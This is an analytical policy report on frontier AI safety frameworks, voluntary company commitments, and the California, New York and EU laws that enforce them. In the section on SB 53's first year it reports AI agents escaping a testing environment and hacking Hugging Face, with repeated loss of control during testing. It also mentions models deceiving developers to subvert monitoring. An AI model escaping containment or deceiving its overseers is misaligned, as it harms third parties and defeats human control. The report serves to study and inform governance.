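Other developers followed Anthropic. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only these three companies. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve, and its December update still listed twelve. Scaling policies spread quickly until early 2025 and then stopped spreading, probably because many of the companies were working to a deadline they had agreed with governments.

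### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. They included Amazon, Google and Microsoft of the United States, Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last gained names in February 2025, and METR puts the final total at twenty. Each signatory promised that by the next summit, in France in February 2025, it would publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks.

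Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework for frontier AI by March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, and the commitments set no penalty for missing it.

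xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline only in a formal sense. On 10 February 2025, as the French summit opened, xAI (2025) released a draft that it expected to apply only to future models "not currently in development". It promised an updated version within three months, but the version that xAI (2025) eventually published is dated 20 August, more than three months late.

The twelve policies also differ in strength. METR finds that all twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. These are the easiest elements to promise. Only nine policies define capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. These counts are generous. METR credits Nvidia with a halting condition, for example, because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause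 development when necessary".

### Four current policies

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all revised their policies since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. Meta announced version 2 of its policy on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026 but calls the older framework the foundation of its approach.

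| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
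| Thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | High and critical risk | Risk tiers, without published values |
| What a crossing requires | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable before release | Mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate | A finding that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named |
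| If a rival has weaker safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | The estimated risk of release falls | No provision in the rules on thresholds and release | No provision |

OpenAI defines its thresholds by comparison with existing dangers. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving novices meaningful help to make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help attackers enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale". In April it added Tracked levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. None of these definitions includes a test score that would settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so two honest assessors could disagree.

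Meta gives the most numbers. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model counts as moderate risk or lower for hacking if it solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Ten attempts make this a fairly sensitive test. If a model succeeds on 13% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

A model that reaches the threshold provisionally counts as high risk until it has had harder tests. Meta's example for biological weapons is less reassuring, because one refusal test requires safe responses to at least 80% of the questions, but only 40% when the tester uses typical attack methods. A model could therefore pass even if those attacks got unsafe answers to more than half of the questions, although Meta says it may demand more of a more dangerous model.

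xAI has gone in the other direction. In August 2025 its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The December version from xAI (2025) still announced quantitative thresholds, but the current one has none. Dropping the MASK threshold may have been no great loss to safety, but an outsider could at least have checked whether xAI met it.

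OpenAI has kept the plainest rule for halting development. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI stops developing it until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, so it can use a dangerous model internally and continue developing it if it judges the security of the weights adequate. For models that greatly speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use.

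Meta's earlier policy labelled its critical threshold "Stop development", and the new one labels it "Develop with Mitigations". The substance has changed less than the label suggests. Meta still promises to continue developing such a model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, and it has widened the definition of critical to cover models that could contribute substantially to a catastrophe while still in development. But it now promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a phrase that a company under pressure could use to excuse almost any shortfall.

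OpenAI added a provision on competitors in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind needs no such exception because it accounts for competitors when it estimates risk. It reasons that if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also treat its security as adequate if it matches that of comparable models elsewhere.

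This reasoning is sound for one company at one moment, but it works badly when everyone uses it. Suppose two equally capable models are on sale, and one blocks 99% of dangerous requests while the other blocks 60%. Attackers will use the less protected model, so the careful developer adds little danger by dropping to 60% as well. After that, neither company can reduce the danger much by improving alone, because attackers would switch to the other model. Both can then truthfully say that they add little risk, and the public is left with two models that have weak safeguards. Google DeepMind recognises part of the problem and says that some protections will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

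### Two threshold crossings in 2026

The promises have had some effect. On 9 July, Meta (2026) reported that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high-risk threshold before mitigations. Meta added several layers of safeguards, judged that they reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released the model. This is how an if-then commitment should work, except that Meta decided whether its own safeguards were good enough.

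On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

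OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and disclosed the problem within a day, but its rule for a Critical model calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate controls. Whether OpenAI satisfied that rule depends on how one reads it. The company could argue that it had not found Astra to be Critical, only failed to rule this out, and that it had specified new controls anyway. But it did not say whether those controls met the Critical standard, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

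### Promises to test and to report

Developers have also made promises about openness, which are easier to check. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models could do. That November, at the UK's summit at Bletchley Park, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Governments announced a new set of voluntary commitments in Seoul a few weeks later.

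The clearest lapse since then is xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released the model, like its predecessors, without publishing any safety testing. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and unsuitable uses and to be open about its risk assessments. AI Lab Watch dates xAI's first model card (a short public report on a model and its tests) to that August, when xAI released its framework, weeks after customers had started using Grok 4. The lapse drew criticism in the press.

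### Scoring the companies

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. A 4.0 is an A and a 2.0 is a C.

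| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul? | Framework published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
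| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

The four highest scorers all have frameworks, but having one does not guarantee a good score. xAI has a framework and still ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. Even on safety frameworks, xAI scores only a third of a grade higher than they do. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

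The index is an imperfect measure of promise-keeping. It grades companies on how safe their practices are, so a company that promised little and kept its word would still do badly. The institute also campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and the seven experts' individual grades are confidential. Some of the indicators are factual, though, such as whether a company has answered the questionnaire on safety practices that the G7 group of rich democracies launched in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had answered it, but Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, had not.

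The reviewers also found gaps among the highest-ranked companies. None of the nine companies had run trials with real people to measure how much its assessed flagship model helps them with a dangerous task. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. The reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

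### Who is left out

Several of the companies without frameworks are Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments, while Z.ai, 01.AI and Minimax signed them but published no framework. These companies operate under Chinese regulation, and the institute thinks the scores of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect this. Z.ai's chief executive has also shown concern about the risks by signing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which no leader of the other eight companies signed. But the Chinese companies without frameworks have published no thresholds that customers or rival governments could hold them to.

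Several of the same companies, and Mistral, release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and scaling policies fit these models poorly. METR points out that a model's safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The decision to release the weights is therefore the last effective safeguard, and the developer has to test what a skilled outsider could modify the model to do. Meta commits to doing this by training a model further in dangerous subjects before it releases the weights. Google DeepMind commits to less, since it may accept lower security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

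New entrants are a smaller gap so far, but a voluntary system cannot close it, because a new company has made no promises and cannot be required to make any. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published a policy saying it would halt development if its models passed certain benchmarks before it had tests for dangerous abilities ready. Inflection AI signed the commitments at Seoul but did not publish a policy.

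### Was there a race to the top?

Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy its policy, and within eighteen months eleven other companies had published similar policies, often with the same structure of thresholds and safeguards. The leading policies have also become broader. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and misalignment, and Meta's has added loss of control and a promise to publish a report with each major release. These developments would be hard to explain without the example that Anthropic and METR set in 2023.

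But example alone did little to spread these policies. Most of them appeared around the Seoul deadline, and the companies that ignored it have not been shamed into catching up. Companies also copied the escape clauses. Anthropic added its footnote about careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted a similar provision six months later. By September 2025, Google DeepMind had allowed itself to match the security of comparable models. Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause in February 2026, and Meta deleted "Stop development" six weeks later. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates support this only in part, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their commitments conditional, and Meta's revision was probably under way before Anthropic's announcement.

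Developers seem to have readily copied safeguards that let them keep selling a model, such as filters, monitoring and tighter security. They have been much less willing to bind themselves to stop. This is roughly what one would expect if they care about their reputation but care more about not falling behind.

Legislation explains some of the recent improvement. The institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. xAI, the company least influenced by its peers' example, stated in December 2025 that its framework complied with California's new law. xAI's current promise to "only proceed with the development" of a model whose risks it finds acceptable repeats a passage in the European Union's code of practice almost word for word.

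## California and New York: laws that hold a developer to its own policy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American law to turn scaling policies into legal duties. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers decide which commitments it contains.

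SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a working group to recommend how the state should regulate frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Legislators weakened SB 53 further before they passed it. The earlier draft that the committee analysed would have required a yearly audit from 2030 of whether each developer was following its own safety protocols, but the final law does not. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made developers' assessments of internal risks confidential.

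### Whom SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but not computation during use, according to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the law applies only to these. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each model they release and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has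 little revenue could therefore train a frontier model without publishing a framework or risking a fine under this law.

### What a large developer has to do

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

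A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

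When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes what it removed and why. The developer does not have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally, but every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from internal use.

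Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The only incident that counts without resulting harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The reporting period starts at discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly may not have to report an incident for some time.

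The whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that they have reasonable cause to believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken this law. It also may not use a contract to silence them. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the whistleblower monthly and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.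 These provisions may matter more than the incident reports, because employees are often the only people who can compare a company's framework with what it does.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for each one. The law gives nobody the power to inspect a developer or stop a release.

### Where New York is stricter

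Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with text from California's law. They also reduced the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

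| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that one has occurred |
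| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
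| Who can sue for it | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The two laws require frameworks that cover the same topics, and Morrison Foerster calls the frameworks identical. But the New York State Senate's text includes the words "in detail", which could matter because they give the attorney general an argument that a vague framework does not comply. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's legislature would have to amend its law to do much of that. An office whose only job is to implement the act is also more likely to notice a missing document than an emergency agency that also handles fires and earthquakes.

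*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of their share of the office's costs. This registration requirement looks rather like a licence, but the statement only identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the section gives the office no grounds for rejecting a company whose models are dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of its unpaid share.

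### Who writes the promise

A large developer in California now breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it, so the penalty F in the compliance formula is no longer zero. The attorney general does not have to prove that the breach hurt anyone, which would be very difficult when the promise was meant to prevent a disaster that has not happened.

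But neither law sets a maximum acceptable level of risk or requires a developer to promise that it will ever stop. A framework that covered all ten topics but committed the company to very little would probably comply with California's law. The developer can also weaken its commitments at any time, provided it publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that the law would prevent companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments to transparency (quoted in Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*), but a company can still abandon a commitment to a safeguard if it does so openly.

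This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a breach is easier to prove when the commitment is precise. xAI's removal of its numerical thresholds and Meta's "commercially practicable" clause on security are both consistent with this, but SB 53 may not have caused them, since companies had loosened their policies before it existed. OpenAI's legal framework, published in May 2026, points the other way because it covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is among the main dangers in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework.

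A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, where the penalty for breaking a framework does not apply. Anthropic took this approach when it announced a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) and left its RSP voluntary. It was the first major developer to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan explains how Anthropic evaluates and reduces risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident.

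There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because a company can then try out a commitment it is not sure it can keep and would probably never write down if a mistake could bring a lawsuit. But the public may read the ambitious policy and assume the state enforces it. Anthropic did not breach its statutory framework when it dropped the RSP's general pause commitment, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Even if the RSP had been the statutory framework, Anthropic could have made the same change by publishing the new version with its reasons, which is roughly what it did.

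SB 53 still covers some statements in the voluntary policy. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general could sue if Anthropic claimed in the RSP to be using a safeguard that it knew it was not using, but would find it much harder to challenge a sincere plan that the company later dropped.

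### The penalty beside the cost of a delay

The smallest company with the full set of duties has an annual revenue of just over $500 million, which comes to

$500 million ÷ 365 ≈ $1.37 million a day.

It therefore earns the maximum penalty for one violation in about 17.5 hours. Suppose that complying delays a model's release by a month, and that the delay costs a tenth of that month's revenue, though the true figure could be much higher. The table adds a company with revenue of $10 billion for illustration.

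| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Time needed to earn $1 million | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 17.5 hours | $4.1 million |
| $10 billion | $27.4 million | 53 minutes | $82 million |

A developer complies when C < p × (F + R). For the larger company, C is $82 million and the fine, F, is $1 million. If the state is certain to catch a violation, p is 1, and the commercial and reputational loss, R, must exceed $81 million for compliance to pay. If the chance of being caught is one in two, R must exceed $163 million. The fine makes almost no difference to either result, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation would not change much.

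The penalty works better for duties that cost little to meet. Publishing a risk assessment the company has already carried out costs very little, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine makes it worth doing. These laws will therefore probably be fairly good at getting documents published and incidents reported, but poor at making a company hold back a valuable model.

### The first year of SB 53

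The clearest complaint so far concerns one of the less demanding duties. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, commits it to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. It instead published evaluations under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not include an assessment of loss of control.

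OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It might argue that it assigned the tiers internally and that its framework did not require it to publish them. But SB 53 separately requires a summary of the results of assessments made under the framework, so this defence might not succeed. The complaint also exposes a weakness in the two-document approach, since a company can carefully follow its voluntary policy and neglect the document the state can enforce.

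If a court counted every missing tier as a separate violation, the 3 × 4 = 12 violations would carry a maximum penalty of $12 million. Under New York's scale, the same omissions could cost $1 million + 11 × $3 million = $34 million. Neither statute specifies whether to count this way, and a court might well treat each release as a single violation.

The more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Yet the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This follows from the law's definitions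 if the agents caused no injury, did far less than $1 billion in damage and did not deceive OpenAI in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have accepted the earlier one. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

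Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and responded to subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

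OpenAI disputes California's account, and no court has yet ruled on the case. A company spokesperson said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

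Bonta can seek much more under the older laws than under SB 53's penalty clause, which provides only for a fine of up to $1 million per violation. He is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place, so the state can use both. If the suit succeeds, California will have gained more power over a frontier developer from general law than from the statute it wrote for the purpose. However, it will have gained that power only after the attack, and one aim of SB 53 was to warn the state beforehand.

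The number of critical safety incidents that developers have reported to California is not public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027, with New York's equivalent due a year later. Secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of a security failure could help an attacker. But a count alone would help attackers very little, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether developers had nothing to report, failed to report incidents they should have, or reported many that the state handled without publicity.

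### The federal attempt to override state laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of avoiding "50 discordant State ones". Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To override state AI laws, the administration needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law displaces them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since that December and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband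 Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

The argument against inconsistent state laws is generally fair, since a company cannot easily follow fifty different definitions of a dangerous model. It is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which now share their main definitions and most of their duties, so a developer can write one framework for both states. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and New York has copied this provision.

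The most serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the override would apply to laws on AI development, so it would probably have suspended both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, the draft required audits of the leading developers. It drew opposition from House Democrats within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and also from unions and consumer advocates.

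Whether such an exchange would be an improvement depends on how strong the federal law is. A strong one might justify losing these two statutes, because an audit could reveal breaches that California now has to learn about from watchdogs, employees or victims. A weak one would remove the existing duties and replace them with little. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in the company's own proposals, and that even then it should displace only the functions the federal regime takes over.

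In December 2026 the states' laws still stand. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's midterms and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. For now, a large developer has to follow its own framework in California, and from 1 January in New York too.

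## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines company-written safety frameworks with a regulator that can test models and take them off the market. Its duties for the most capable models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Because the Act itself requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate risk, they cannot, at least on paper, reduce their legal duties by weakening their own frameworks, as they can in California.

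### Models with systemic risk

According to the European Commission, the Act covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition, which says that a systemic risk is specific to the abilities of the most capable models, can spread widely through the products built on them, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact must arise either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

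That definition is hard to apply to a particular model with confidence, so the Act also sets a compute threshold. It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model has unusual characteristics and poses no systemic risk, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities, its number of users or its access to tools. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with a frontier model and few customers has the full set of duties in Europe, although it escapes most of California's law.

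Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* set out those duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
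- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Frontier models age so quickly that this matters little.

### The safety and security chapter

The Act does not explain how to carry out these duties, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice that does. It published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

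A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework similar to the scaling policies that Anthropic and others already had. The company sorts risk into tiers defined by what a model can do, and decides in advance which level of risk it will accept. The chapter names four risks that every framework must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's legal framework covers the same four risks and is broader than its voluntary policy, and the Code is a more likely reason for that added breadth than California's law. METR (2025) has published an outline that any developer may copy, with a section for estimating when future models will reach higher tiers.

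The developer then assesses each model against its framework. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must not develop it further or release it until it has reduced the risk. By the time it releases the model, the developer sends the AI Office a model report describing the assessment, the safeguards and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. In some cases it can send an interim report by then and the full one within 15 business days. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, so the requirement is not a licence.

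The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". An initial report is due within 2 days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. These categories are much wider than California's.

The public gets less information than it does in California. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to reduce risk. The regulator therefore sees much more than journalists, researchers or watchdogs do. In California, a watchdog complained about OpenAI's missing risk tiers after comparing two public documents, but nobody outside the AI Office could make such a comparison with a confidential model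 report.

### When a developer can skip the external evaluation

Signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. Appendix 3.5 of the chapter allows two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer", with regard to the risk in question, than a reference model whose risks the developer has good grounds to consider acceptable.
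2. The developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and prompt notice to the evaluators it has identified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

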